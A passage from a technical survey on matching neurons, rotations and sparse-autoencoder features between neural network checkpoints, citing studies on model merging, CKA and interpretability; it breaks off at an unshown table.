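A plain rotation does much worse than a permutation with scaling, even though it handles the mixed pair perfectly. Its error comes from the four doubled neurons, which need a scale factor of 2, and the two new ones, which need a scale factor of 0. With scale factors added, the rotation does slightly better than the permutation with scaling, and the difference of 1 comes entirely from the mixed pair.

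One can divide each neuron in both checkpoints by its root mean square on the fitting text, solve the Procrustes problem, and then fit one scale factor for each output neuron. Neurons that hardly ever fire should be left out of this step, since dividing by a tiny number amplifies their noise. Errors should also be checked for each neuron, because in the example the overall gap is only 0.9 percentage points even though half the variance of the two mixed neurons is missing.

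A few extreme tokens can also distort the comparison, because squared error gives them heavy weight. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) left out the first token of each sentence, and the last if it was punctuation or a special token. In most of their models, the residual stream at these tokens was orders of magnitude larger than elsewhere, which inflated the results.

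### One-to-one, few-to-one and many-to-many

Li and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind with their independently trained image classifiers. They first looked for one-to-one matches between neurons, then predicted each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of neurons in the other. The table covers the five convolutional layers.

| Layer | Neurons with no partner above 0.5 correlation | Prediction loss, no penalty | Lowest prediction loss with a penalty |
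|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0.170 | 0.162 |
| 2 | 37% | 0.372 | 0.337 |
| 3 | 63% | 0.434 | 0.383 |
| 4 | 92% | 0.478 | 0.423 |
| 5 | 75% | 0.484 | 0.436 |

The fit penalized the absolute size of the weights, which drives most of them to exactly zero. With the heaviest penalty, the loss was close to 0.5 in every layer, which is probably about the loss of an all-zero map. If so, the best linear map explained roughly two thirds of the variance in layer 1 but only about 15% in layer 4.

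In the first two layers, a few neurons predicted nearly as well as all of them. In layer 2, using an average of 2.5 neurons per prediction gave a loss of 0.392, compared with 0.372 when the map could use every neuron without a penalty. In layer 1, an average of 4.7 neurons gave a loss of 0.235. Many neurons without a single good partner therefore had a small group of partners. Li and colleagues concluded that these layers use a mixture of local codes, where one neuron carries a feature, and slightly distributed ones.

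They also grouped neurons from both networks by how well they predicted each other. Most of the smallest groups contained one neuron from each network. Some larger groups contained four from each, and the two sets of four seemed to span the same four-dimensional space using different axes. A permutation cannot align the two sets, but a rotation confined to those four neurons might.

The results for layers 3 to 5 are harder to interpret because even the unpenalised map did badly there, and Li and colleagues could not explain why. A light penalty improved the loss in all five layers, which suggests that the unpenalised maps were overfitted or not fully trained. A badly fitted linear map makes one-to-one matching look closer to sufficient than it is, so solving the least-squares problem exactly is safer than training the map by gradient descent.

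### Similarity scores that allow different maps

Some studies compare networks without fitting a map. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) computes the similarity of every pair of inputs within each network, then measures how closely the two networks' similarities match. In its simplest form, the similarity is the dot product of two activation vectors, which stays the same when both vectors are rotated together. Godfrey and colleagues built a version for ReLU layers by replacing the sum in the dot product with its largest term.

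In the two-neuron network, the activation vectors (4, 1) and (0, 4) have a dot product of 0 + 4 = 4, and the largest term is also 4. After the 45-degree rotation from the first section, the terms are 10 and −6, so the dot product is still 4 but the largest term is 10. Reordering the neurons changes neither value, but rescaling a neuron can change both, so both require putting the neurons on a common scale first.

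The difference between the two versions' scores does not measure the variance that a permutation fails to explain, because the versions use different measures of similarity and neither score is a fraction of variance. Errors from fitted maps are easier to interpret in a test of sufficiency.

### Permutation, rotation and linear maps on the same pairs

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, fitted three classes of map to the same pairs of independently trained models. The permutation could also reverse signs, and the rotation included one overall scale factor. The table shows the average distance between the mapped and actual activation vectors, divided by the largest distance between any two vectors in the layer. Masked autoencoders learn to fill in hidden parts of their input. The last column is for a method explained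 below.

| Pair | Signed permutation | Rotation | General linear map | ICA, then signed permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, two seeds | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoders, one pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| Masked autoencoders, another pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 |
| ResNet-18, two runs | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

Signed permutation is not sufficient for any of these pairs. A general linear map removes 40% of the error that signed permutation leaves for Pythia, a small language model, and 54% for ResNet-18, an image classifier. Rotation alone achieves 78% of this reduction for Pythia and 85% for ResNet-18. Most of the error that the general linear map removes in these two pairs therefore seems to come from mixing between coordinates.

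These numbers probably overstate the case against a permutation with scaling, because Nelson and colleagues scored the maps on the data used to fit them, which favours the general linear map, and gave the permutation no separate scale factor for each coordinate. Errors in different rows are also not comparable, because one extreme activation vector can increase the largest distance and shrink all the errors in one row.

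The choice of layer also matters. The Pythia activations come from the last hidden layer before the output, which is part of the residual stream rather than a set of MLP neurons. Rotating the stream does not change the model's function, so it is no surprise that a rotation fits two runs better than a permutation. The ResNet-18 result is better evidence about neurons, because in the standard design the coordinates of its last hidden layer are averages of ReLU outputs.

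Nelson and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect rotations. Suppose that two networks compute the same function, and that the layers after a given point are smooth and invertible and change small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L in either direction. Then the activations at that point differ from a rotation or reflection, plus a shift, by at most

c√(2L + L²) × the diameter of the layer's activations,

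where c depends on the number of dimensions. In three dimensions c is about 18.8. If the later layers distort distances by only 1%, the bound is already about 2.7 diameters, which is useless, since the error of any sensible map is smaller than that. The theorem makes rotation a plausible first guess but doesn't predict how well it will fit a real layer.

### Finding axes in each model separately

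The last column of the table uses independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for axes along which the data vary as independently as possible. It tests whether two models share natural axes other than their coordinate axes.

ICA usually begins by whitening each model's activations, which makes all directions uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. If the two models differ by an invertible linear map, their whitened activations differ only by a rotation or reflection, because no other linear map keeps all variances equal and all correlations zero. ICA then rotates each model's activations until their distribution along each axis is as far from a bell curve as possible. A mixture of independent signals tends to look more like a bell curve than the signals themselves, so this rotation tends to separate the signals. ICA finds each model's axes without using the other model, and only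 the order and signs of the axes remain to be matched.

Nelson and colleagues found that this closed 25% of the gap between permutation and rotation for Pythia, 38% and 59% for the masked autoencoders, and 40% for ResNet-18. Part of the mixing between runs therefore follows a pattern that one can recover from each model alone. For Pythia, however, the error fell only from 0.219 to 0.202, so most of the mismatch remained.

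ICA also can't determine unique axes when the activity in several directions is Gaussian, because every rotation of those directions fits equally well. Two runs can therefore return different axes. Even when ICA works, each component is a weighted sum of neurons, so a good match between components shows that two models share directions, but not that they share neurons.

### Rotating the neuron axes at random

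A rotation may fit better than a permutation even if individual neurons still carry specific information. The rotated baseline described earlier can test whether they do, because a random rotation preserves every distance between activation vectors but replaces each neuron with a mixture of neurons. If the neuron axes were arbitrary, these mixtures would match the other network as well as the original neurons did.

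Khosla and Williams rotated the activations gradually, using fractional powers Q^α of a random rotation Q, from α = 0 (no rotation) to α = 1 (the full rotation). They compared convolutional image classifiers with different seeds, different architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16) and different training data (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). In each case similarity fell as α increased, in both early and late layers, so the axes in these networks are not arbitrary.

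The effect is much smaller in language models, at least in the residual stream. De Varda and colleagues compared Pythia-160M with eleven other language models and with a second Pythia-160M trained from another seed. They ran 627 sentences through each model, used some of them to match each coordinate to its best partner, and scored the pairs on held-out sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a complete random rotation. The original axes scored higher in all twelve comparisons, by an average of 0.021. The two Pythia-160M models had the highest correlation, 0.30, but rotation lowered it by a similar amount.

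Over 90% of the 0.27 score remains in the rotated baseline, where the coordinates are random mixtures, so most of the score reflects similar overall geometry. Without this baseline, someone might have read 0.27 as the amount of agreement between individual coordinates.

De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gives the highest one-to-one score on held-out data, and it scored much higher than the original axes. They call the original axes "partially canonical", meaning better than random but far from the best. A better rotation than the one they found may exist, because they fitted it on about 376 sentences and a rotation of Pythia-160M's 768 coordinates has 294,528 free parameters. They note that in vision networks the original axes score much closer to the best rotation.

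The small advantage of the original axes seems to come mostly from training. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models of five sizes at 29 points in training. The gap between original and rotated axes averaged 0.003 before training, which was not significant, and 0.014 at the end. Most of the increase came after step 30,000 of 143,000. One possible cause is the Adam optimiser, whose updates depend on the choice of axes.

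In the two largest models, the one-to-one score rose early and then fell, while a similarity measure unaffected by rotations kept rising. Two runs can therefore become more alike in overall geometry even as their individual coordinates become less alike.

An average can also hide a few neurons that match very well. For example, about 1.3% of GPT2-medium's neurons are the "universal neurons" described earlier, whose advantage over random mixtures is more than 0.5. If their advantage were exactly 0.5 and the other neurons had none, the model's average would be only 0.0065. Reporting the advantage for each neuron is therefore better than reporting one number for the layer.

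### Axes that matter but differ between runs

A network may depend on particular axes even if another training run would produce different ones. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) tested separately whether networks depend on their particular axes and whether different runs converge to the same ones.

To see whether axes matter, they extended Godfrey and colleagues' retraining test. They rotated and froze one layer of an image classifier after another, retraining the later layers each time, and compared the result with a network whose early layers had never been trained. The rotated layers did about as badly as the untrained ones, so a random rotation destroyed most of the benefit of training them.

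To test whether different training runs produce the same axes, neurons were matched between independently trained ResNet20 networks of increasing width. The networks became easier to average as they grew wider, but the correlation between matched neurons hardly changed. Wide networks were also easier to average without any permutation, and even averaging a trained network with a random one did less damage at larger widths. Wide networks seem to be more robust to noise, which would explain the lower barriers even if the matching did not improve.

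They also found that two untrained networks had a higher matched correlation than two trained ones, except at the narrowest widths. This is a strong reason to include the untrained baseline described earlier.

Godfrey and colleagues' count of interpretable channels, described earlier, also suggests that axes matter where a ReLU acts on them. Besides the two versions of ResNet-50, they tested a ConvNeXt model, which applies no activation function to the residual output. Rotation did not reduce the number of interpretable channels in that model either.

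### Applying the tests to related checkpoints

All the fitted maps and random rotations in this section compare independent runs. Comparisons of related checkpoints need held-out text, equal scaling and rotated or untrained baselines just as much, but the gap sizes found here do not apply to them, because a fine-tuned model inherits its parent's axes.

An experiment by Brown and colleagues comes closest to testing related checkpoints. They trained one network, copied its first few blocks into a second, froze those blocks, and trained the rest of the second network from new random weights. Sharing just two blocks significantly raised the correlation between matched neurons in both ConvNeXt models and vision transformers. In the ConvNeXt models, it also improved stitching without a map. If sharing two blocks has this effect, a descendant that starts with all its parent's weights should keep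 its axes much more closely. This is an inference, because neither network was a fine-tuned version of the other.

A parent and its descendant easily match better than they would after a random rotation, so a more informative test is to fit the best rotation and measure how far it is from the identity, as Zhang and Goldstein did for the retokenised Qwen model. In an MLP, one can also fit the rotation separately on each half of the text and check whether it departs from the identity in the same way.

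If the general linear map does better than PD for some neuron, the neuron's old feature may have spread over several neurons. The map may also do better only because neurons within one model are correlated, so it can often predict a neuron from others that respond to similar text. To measure this effect, one can predict each parent neuron from all the other neurons in the parent. If they explain 60% of its variance on held-out text, a general map that explains 60% of the variance of the corresponding descendant neuron is weak evidence that the feature has spread.

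The sparse penalty that Li and colleagues used can help distinguish these cases. Applying it to the correction E shows which parent neurons the map needs besides the matched one. If two or three are enough, and the same ones appear on both halves of the text, the neuron has probably mixed with a small group, and one can compare that group's weights directly. If the prediction needs hundreds of neurons, each with a small weight, matching individual neurons reveals little more about that feature.

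## Using a more general map where one-to-one matching fails

One-to-one matching can fail because the residual stream has rotated, a feature has spread over several neurons, one neuron has split into two, or two have merged into one. The layers may also differ in width, or one checkpoint may lack a feature that the other has. All of these can leave a neuron without a good match, but they require different maps.

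### A 45-degree rotation

Suppose two coordinates of a parent's residual stream have the activations a = (1, 1, −1, −1) and b = (1, −1, 1, −1) on four inputs. They are uncorrelated. In the descendant, a 45-degree rotation has mixed them:

- a′ = (a + b)/√2 = (1.41, 0, 0, −1.41)
- b′ = (b − a)/√2 = (0, −1.41, 1.41, 0)

The correlations are:

| | a′ | b′ |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| b | 0.71 | 0.71 |

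Even the best partner explains only half of a coordinate's variance. If we score pairs by absolute value, the two possible pairings tie. On real text, noise would then determine which pairing scores higher, and the partners could change between two halves of the text. But a′ and b′ together still contain all the information in a and b, because (a′ − b′)/√2 equals a exactly and (a′ + b′)/√2 equals b.

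Wider mixing lowers the correlations further. If each new coordinate mixes k uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance in equal parts, its highest correlation with any of them is 1/√k, or 0.1 for a hundred coordinates. If the 4,096 channels in the residual stream of Llama 2-7B were also uncorrelated and equal in variance, then after a random rotation of all of them, a new channel's highest correlation with any original channel would typically be only about 0.06.

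### Telling the failures apart

A split neuron can produce the same correlation of about 0.71. Suppose a neuron fires at strength 1 on French and German text, and after fine-tuning one neuron fires only on French and another only on German. If the two languages are equally common and both are rare in the sample, each new neuron correlates with the old one at about 0.71.

Predicting each checkpoint's activations from the other's distinguishes a rotation from a split. After a rotation, the predictions are perfect in both directions. After a split, the two new neurons add up to the old one, so they predict it perfectly. But the old neuron responds to French and German alike, so it leaves half of each new neuron's activity unexplained. Other parent neurons may explain the rest if they distinguish the two languages. A merger has the reverse pattern.

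A ReLU neuron can also split into two scaled copies of itself. Both copies then correlate perfectly with the original, and the split appears as a pair of near-duplicate neurons within one checkpoint.

| What happened | One-to-one correlations | Predicting the descendant from the parent | Predicting the parent from the descendant | Map to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The residual stream rotated | low for nearly every channel | good | good | one rotation for the whole stream |
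| A feature spread over several neurons | moderate with each of them | good | good | sparse many-to-one map |
| One neuron split into two | about 0.71 with each half | poor for each half | good | sparse map from descendant to parent |
| Two neurons merged | about 0.71 with each original | good | poor for each original | sparse map from parent to descendant |
| The descendant is narrower | high for the surviving neurons | good | poor for the removed neurons | rectangular assignment |
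| The descendant gained a feature | no partner above chance | poor for that neuron | good | none; leave the neuron unmatched |

### Four remedies

A sparse many-to-one map predicts each descendant neuron from a few parent neurons. One can start with the matched partner, then repeatedly add the parent neuron that most reduces the error and refit the weights, stopping when another neuron no longer reduces the error on validation text. In the 45-degree example, one extra coordinate reduces the unexplained variance from 50% to zero. The map is easy to inspect because it lists only a few parent neurons for each descendant.

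An orthogonal map suits the residual stream, where a rotation is an exact symmetry. If the two models have different widths, a rectangular matrix can map the narrower model's activations into the wider model's space without distorting them.

A low-rank correction keeps the matching and adds a limited amount of mixing. It has the same form as before, M = PD + E, but E now has a small rank r. To fit it:

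1. Compute what the matching misses, R′ − RPD.
2. Predict this remainder from R by ordinary least squares, which gives a full matrix E₀.
3. Find the r directions in which the predictions RE₀ vary most, using a singular value decomposition, and put them in the columns of a matrix V.
4. Set E = E₀VVᵀ.

This is the best correction of rank r on the fitting data. For a Llama 2 MLP with 11,008 neurons, a correction of rank 16 has 352,000 free parameters, compared with about 61 million for a rotation and 121 million for a general linear map. But unlike a rotation, it can stretch distances. Rotating one pair of neurons by 45 degrees is a correction of rank 2, so such a map can repair one mixed pair without changing the other 11,006 neurons.

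An unrestricted linear map is mainly useful as a yardstick, since its error on new text estimates how much any linear map could explain.

### Rotating the residual stream in transformers

Theus and colleagues tested how much rotations help by averaging the weights of independently trained transformers. They sort the changes that different components permit into four classes:

| Class | What the matrix does | Where it applies |
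|---|---|---|
| Permutation | reorders units | GELU, sigmoid and tanh layers |
| Semi-permutation | can also divide one unit among several, in shares that add up to 1 | ReLU layers, attention heads |
| Orthogonal | rotates or reflects | the residual stream with RMSNorm |
| Invertible | applies any reversible linear change | linear layers, including the query-key and value-output products |

They present each class as a subset of the next, but semi-permutations do not fit this order because some of them are not orthogonal. For example, splitting a neuron into two equal halves gives the matrix a column with entries ½ and ½. That column has length 0.71, while every column of an orthogonal matrix has length 1.

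Their weight matching repeats three steps:

1. Fit one rotation for the whole residual stream by solving the Procrustes problem on the weights along it.
2. Apply that rotation and match the MLP neurons in each block by solving an assignment problem.
3. Match the attention heads in the same way, comparing their query-key and value-output products.

On the image models, the procedure settled after five rounds. When the residual stream could only be permuted, extra rounds did not significantly improve the results.

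A second method, learned matching, starts from that result and adjusts all the maps to reduce the averaged model's loss, as Ainsworth and colleagues did for permutations alone. At each step it rounds the neuron and head maps to the nearest permutations and the residual-stream map to the nearest rotation, and gives each model between 40% and 60% of the weight in the average. When learned matching started from the identity instead, it still left a barrier after 15 passes through the data.

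They trained small vision transformers from four random seeds and two small GPT-2-style language models. All had six layers. The table gives the loss barriers:

| Method | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2, BookCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching, with a rotation | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, stream permuted | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
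| Learned matching, stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The last two rows differ only in the map for the residual stream, and both use permutations for the MLP neurons. Using a rotation for the residual stream therefore removes a clear barrier on the image tasks, but the language models still have a barrier of 0.41. If the loss is in nats per token, that corresponds to a perplexity (a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text) about 50% higher.

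Learned matching changed the rotation but left the permutations of neurons and heads almost unchanged. This is fairly good evidence that permutation fails in these transformers because of the residual stream, not the MLP neurons. It does not prove that permutation is sufficient for the neurons, because networks can have a low barrier without closely matched neurons.

The rotation that weight matching found had angles spread almost evenly around the circle, as a random rotation would. That is normal for independent runs, but between a parent and its descendant it would suggest that someone deliberately rotated the weights.

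They also aligned vision transformers of widths 256 and 512 using a rectangular rotation. The loss still rose near the smaller model, and they found a path without a barrier only by giving more weight to the larger one.

A further experiment matched MLP neurons and attention heads using a soft permutation, a more general map in which one unit can have several partners. This often improved the averaged model, so one-to-one matching may leave something out for these units too. However, the aligned model no longer computed quite the same function as before. A soft permutation therefore only approximates a symmetry, and one should check its effect on the aligned model as well as on the averaged one.

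### PLeaS: permutation, then least squares

Averaging weights can fail even after the best permutation, because matched neurons agree only in part. Let z_A and z_B be the matched activations entering a layer, and W_A and W_B the two models' weights for that layer. Multiplying the average weights by the average activations gives

¼(W_A z_A + W_B z_B + W_A z_B + W_B z_A).

The last two terms apply one model's weights to the other model's activations. If the activations differ, neither model computes anything that corresponds to those terms.

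Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2024), in *PLeaS*, replace the averaged weights with fitted ones. They first match the neurons with a permutation, as in *Git Re-Basin*. They then choose each layer's weights W to minimise

‖(Z_A + Z_B)W − (Z′_A + Z′_B)‖²,

where Z_A and Z_B hold the matched activations entering the layer, with one row per input, and Z′_A and Z′_B hold those entering the next layer. Each layer is a separate least-squares problem. The merged model thus imitates an ensemble of the two.

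They tested this on pairs of ResNet-50 classifiers that had the same 345 classes but were fine-tuned on different kinds of pictures, such as clip art, paintings and photographs. The table shows the merged models' average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Separately trained ancestors | One shared ancestor |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1.5 | 53.3 |
| Least squares without a permutation | 12.1 | 54.3 |
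| Permutation alone | 17.8 | not reported |
| Permutation, then least squares | 38.6 | 54.8 |
| The same, in a model 20% larger | 51.9 | 58.5 |
| Ensemble of both models | 57.4 | 58.6 |

For models with separate ancestors, the second step more than doubles the accuracy of permutation alone, and least squares without a permutation does badly. For models with a shared ancestor, the whole procedure gains only 1.5 points over plain averaging, as one would expect if most of their neurons had stayed in the same positions.

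The larger merged model combines only the most similar pairs of neurons and keeps the others separate. If a layer has h neurons in each model and k pairs are similar enough to merge, the new layer has 2h − k neurons. A 20% increase in size, spread evenly over the network, would leave about a tenth of each layer's neurons unmerged. When the two models share an ancestor, that is enough for the merged model to perform as well as the ensemble. A minority of incompatible neurons therefore seems to cause most of the performance loss, which supports keeping poorly matched neurons separate.

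The fitted weights belong to a new network and do not map one model's neurons onto the other's. Like the rescaling in REPAIR, they improve the performance of a network that combines two models, but this improvement is not evidence that the matched neurons represent the same features.

### Rotations between models of different sizes

Rotations can also carry a fine-tuning update from one model to another. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, start with the change that fine-tuning made to a layer's weights in model A, τ_A. They run the same examples through the base versions of A and B, and use Procrustes to fit one rectangular rotation, T_in, to the layer's inputs and another, T_out, to its outputs. The update for model B is then

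τ_B = T_outᵀ τ_A T_in.

They moved updates between two vision transformers of different widths, trained independently on different images. Without an update, model B averaged 58.8% accuracy on eight tasks. The table shows its accuracy after updates fitted on one or five batches of 32 images.

| How the update was obtained | One batch | Five batches |
|---|---|---|
| Carried over by rotations | 64.6 | 66.6 |
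| Solved directly by least squares | 42.4 | 56.8 |
| The same, with a penalty on large weights | 57.7 | 60.3 |
| Random update, carried over by rotations | 59.1 | 58.9 |

The random-update control rules out the possibility that any change passed through the rotations would help. Fully fine-tuning B reached 90.4%, so the rotations transferred only part of what A had learned.

An unrestricted least-squares map made the model worse than applying no update, because the sampled activations have little or no component along some directions of activation space. If H is the matrix of sampled activations and Δ is any matrix with HΔ = 0, then the maps T and T + Δ fit the sample equally well but can behave very differently on new inputs. Restricting the map to a rotation prevents it from amplifying these directions.

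Alignment mattered even between models of equal width. Adding A's update directly to an independently pretrained model of the same design raised its accuracy by 0.3 points, while adding it after applying rotations fitted on one image per class raised accuracy by 11.1 points. Rinaldi and colleagues chose the strength of each update using validation data, which somewhat inflates all these results. They also fitted rotations inside the MLPs, where a rotation is not a symmetry. The results therefore show that a rotation can be a useful approximation there, but they don't show that the two models' neurons are rotated copies of each other.

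A rotation needs to be tested separately on new data to see how well it works. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, rotated the activations of Pythia language models, from 14 million parameters upwards, into the 5,120-dimensional space of the 12-billion-parameter model. Of the features learned from the largest model, under 5% were active in models below 200 million parameters and about 95% were active in the 410-million-parameter model.

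The alignment check used CKA and a comparison of the cosine similarities between pairs of inputs. Rotation doesn't change either score, so a useless rotation would have passed as easily as the best one. Part of the sudden jump may therefore come from differences in how well each model could be aligned. The fitted map's error on held-out questions would have been a better check.

*When Embedding Models Meet* (Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the dot products between pairs of vectors differ by δ (root mean square) between two models, the best rotation leaves a mean squared distance of at most δ√(2D) between corresponding vectors, where D is the number of dimensions. For δ = 0.01, this bound is 0.1 in 50 dimensions but 0.9 in 4,096. Perpendicular unit vectors have a squared distance of 2, so the guarantee is weak for a wide layer unless the dot products agree almost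 exactly.

They also retrained a film recommender on successive six-month periods of ratings and aligned each version with the first. A rotation did better than the best-fitting linear map at finding similar films across versions. This recommender depends only on dot products, so a rotation is its exact symmetry. The extra freedom of a linear map only distorted the geometry.

### When the map supplies the resemblance

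Suppose a parent has twelve neurons, one for the name of each month, and its descendant has a neuron that responds to any month. If the months are equally common, the new neuron correlates with each old one at about 0.29. A linear map that adds up the twelve old neurons predicts the new one perfectly, but this does not show that the parent already had the feature. If no later layer in the parent added those neurons together, only the map did the addition, and the parent did not use months as a category.

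A new feature can also look partly inherited from the parent. Suppose a descendant neuron fires only on French medical text, and the parent has one neuron for French and another for medicine. If half the tokens are French and, independently, half are medical, the best weighted sum of the two parent neurons explains two thirds of the new neuron's activity, although no parent neuron detects the combination. If each proportion is a tenth, the best weighted sum explains 18%. The apparent overlap therefore depends on the text used for the comparison.

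A model can score high on a flexible similarity measure and still not work. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* trained corrupted language models to match the original model's internal activations until CKA reached about 0.99. The restored model's perplexity was still 100 to 10,000 times worse than the original's, and their top next-token predictions almost never matched. Training on the original's output probabilities instead brought perplexity within about 1% of the original's, without improving the match between activations. This is a single-author preprint, but it is a strong warning against inferring shared function from a score like CKA, which ignores rotations.

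A rotation also makes it harder to match individual neurons, because each aligned coordinate may mix all the neurons in the layer. Researchers can then no longer say which neuron became which, reuse a label written for a single neuron, or compare the effects of removing a neuron from each model.

The fitted matrix shows how serious this is. For a column of a rotation with entries q₁, …, q_h, the quantity

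1/(q₁⁴ + … + q_h⁴)

is the effective number of neurons in the mixture. It is 1 if the column picks out a single neuron and 2 for the 45-degree rotation. For a random rotation of 4,096 coordinates it is about 1,366. If most columns score close to 1, the rotation is nearly a permutation with some signs reversed, and individual neurons still have clear partners.

### When to move to a larger class

The choice of map should depend on the layer's exact symmetries, the gain on held-out text and a comparison with an unrelated model. One way to combine them is as follows:

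1. Start with the layer's exact symmetry. In the residual stream this is a single rotation, which needs no further justification. In a gated MLP it is a permutation with non-zero scale factors.
2. Allow a few extra neurons, then a low-rank correction, then a general linear map. At each step, measure the fall in unexplained variance on held-out documents, and continue only if it appears on both halves of the text.
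3. Repeat the step with extra neurons from an unrelated model that has processed the same text. Any improvement they bring comes from properties of the text or from features that many models learn, not from common descent.
4. Use the larger class only for the neurons where the parent's extra neurons help clearly more than the unrelated model's. Keep the one-to-one match for the rest.

Suppose a neuron's matched partner leaves 12% of its activity unexplained. Adding three more neurons from the parent lowers this to 5%, while adding the best three from an unrelated model lowers it to 10%. The parent's neurons do 5 points better, so the more general map is worth using for this neuron. If the unrelated model had also reached 5%, we would have learned nothing specific to the two checkpoints from the more general map.

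## Matching sparse-autoencoder features instead of neurons

A general linear map can show that a feature has spread over several neurons, but it predicts whole neurons, and one neuron can carry several features. Suppose a parent neuron responds to French text and to JavaScript, and fine-tuning removes the response to JavaScript. If both kinds of text are rare and equally common, the old and new versions of the neuron correlate at about 0.71, but we can't tell from this number which response was lost. Comparing directions in activation space might show this, because a direction for French would have a near-perfect match and a direction for JavaScript would have none.

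Researchers usually look for such directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The method assumes that a model represents more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. It also assumes that each feature has its own direction and that only a few features are active at a time.

### How an SAE works

An SAE takes an activation vector x, computes a long list of latents f, and uses them to reconstruct x:

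f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Each latent has a row of W_enc, which determines when it fires, and a column of W_dec, the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Training reduces the squared distance between the input x and the reconstruction x̂ while keeping most latents at zero. Some SAEs use ReLU and penalise the sum of the latents' activations (an L1 penalty). TopK SAEs keep the k largest activations and set the rest to zero. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) expanded the 512 coordinates of Pythia-70M's residual stream into 8,192 latents and let 64, 128 or 256 of them fire at once.

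An SAE is a network with one hidden layer. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that its latents can therefore be reordered and, with ReLU, rescaled by positive factors like hidden neurons, without changing the output if the decoder is adjusted to match. But an L1 penalty depends on scale, so training could lower it without changing the output by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder column. The standard recipe prevents this by fixing the length of each decoder column at 1, so the latents can no longer be rescaled freely. In a TopK SAE, rescaling one latent can change the output even if its decoder column is rescaled to compensate, because it can change which latents are among the k largest.

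Fixing the lengths of the decoder columns does not remove a real difference in scale between two checkpoints. If fine-tuning makes activations along one residual-stream direction 1.5 times as large, two separately trained SAEs can have identical decoder columns for that direction, while the fine-tuned checkpoint's latent fires 1.5 times as strongly. Fitting a scale factor between the two latents' activations measures this difference, as it does for neurons.

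In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) instead move the scale into the weights before matching, in a method they call SAE Match. Their SAEs use JumpReLU, which passes a value on only if it exceeds a learned threshold θ. They divide each latent's encoder row and bias by θ and multiply its decoder column by θ. This sets every threshold to 1 and leaves the SAE's output unchanged. The new decoder column equals the smallest contribution the latent can make when it fires. Two latents with identical unit decoder columns and thresholds of 2 and 6 have a cosine similarity of 1, but after this step the squared distance between their decoder columns is 16.

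Balagansky and colleagues then matched latents between layers of Gemma 2, not between checkpoints, by solving the assignment problem on squared distances between these weights. A language model compared written descriptions of the matched latents and rated the matches better with the rescaling than without it, though almost no pairs in the first ten layers had the same meaning. Paulo and Belrose learned from the SAEs' developers that every SAE in the collection had started from the same random seed, so the good matches probably depend on the shared seed. Squared distance also gives long vectors more weight, so SAE Match counts similar scale as evidence of a match. Cosine similarity is safer when one checkpoint's activations may simply be larger.

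### Applying the base model's SAE to the descendant

The cheapest way to compare two related checkpoints is to use one SAE for both:

1. Take an SAE trained on one layer of the base model, and freeze it.
2. Run the same text through both checkpoints and encode both sets of activations.
3. Compare latent i in one with latent i in the other.
4. Compare how well the SAE reconstructs each checkpoint's activations.

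No assignment is needed because both checkpoints share one list of latents. But the checkpoints must represent the layer in the same basis. If the descendant's residual stream has been rotated or its MLP neurons shuffled, this has to be undone with a fitted map before encoding.

The main failure is that a frozen SAE has no latent for a new feature. The new feature either adds to the reconstruction error or activates old latents that point partly the same way, which makes it look like a change in old features. The reconstruction error therefore needs checking first. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) measured it in models pruned by setting individual weights to zero. The SAE left 1.1% of the variance unexplained on the original Gemma 3 1B, and 2.4% after half the weights were removed with Wanda, a pruning method that takes the inputs into account. When the smallest half of the weights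 were removed instead, the SAE left 7.7% unexplained, and the average number of active latents fell from 11.4 to 4.5. For Gemma 2 2B, the SAE left 26.7% unexplained even on the original model, so it could miss a large change.

Two studies from 2026 applied frozen SAEs to fine-tuned models. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on LIMO, a set of 817 mathematics problems, and encoded the residual stream at layer 25 before and after fine-tuning. The 100 latents that changed most accounted for 25% of the total change, while the raw coordinates of the residual stream changed much more evenly. Zeroing the most-changed latents quickly lowered accuracy on a mathematics test, whereas zeroing random ones had little effect.

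Some of that contrast would appear in any sparse code. Most latents don't fire on mathematical text, so the change must be in the few that do, and zeroing random latents removes very little. Latents with activity similar to those that changed would be a fairer control. More surprisingly, Zhang and colleagues could partly predict the changes without fine-tuning. They put worked solutions from LIMO into the prompt and recorded which latents shifted. Of the 100 latents that shifted most, 57 were also among the 100 that fine-tuning changed most. They then scored how strongly each subject in MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, engaged the predicted latents. These scores correlated at above 0.7 with the actual changes in accuracy for each of three models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

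Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B IT separately on four tasks, using 50 examples for tool calling and 2,000 for each of the others. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned models at the end of training, for the raw activations and for the 262,144 latents of an SAE.

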